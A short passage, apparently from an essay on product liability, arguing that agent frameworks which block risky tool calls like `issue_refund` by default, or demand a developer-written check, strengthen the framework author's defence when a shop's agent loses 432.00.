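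The directive's defence for component makers may encourage both the framework's author and the shop to do more. If the framework blocks risky calls by default and the shop turns the block off, the author can attribute the resulting defect to the shop's design. An author who ships the framework without a block has a weaker argument, especially if running unchecked calls is the normal way to use it.

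A framework could also refuse to run `issue_refund` until the developer has supplied a function to check it. The framework's author wouldn't need to know the shop's rules, and the developer couldn't overlook the need for a check. The developer could still write a function that accepts every refund, but it would then be harder to hold the framework responsible for the missing 432.00.
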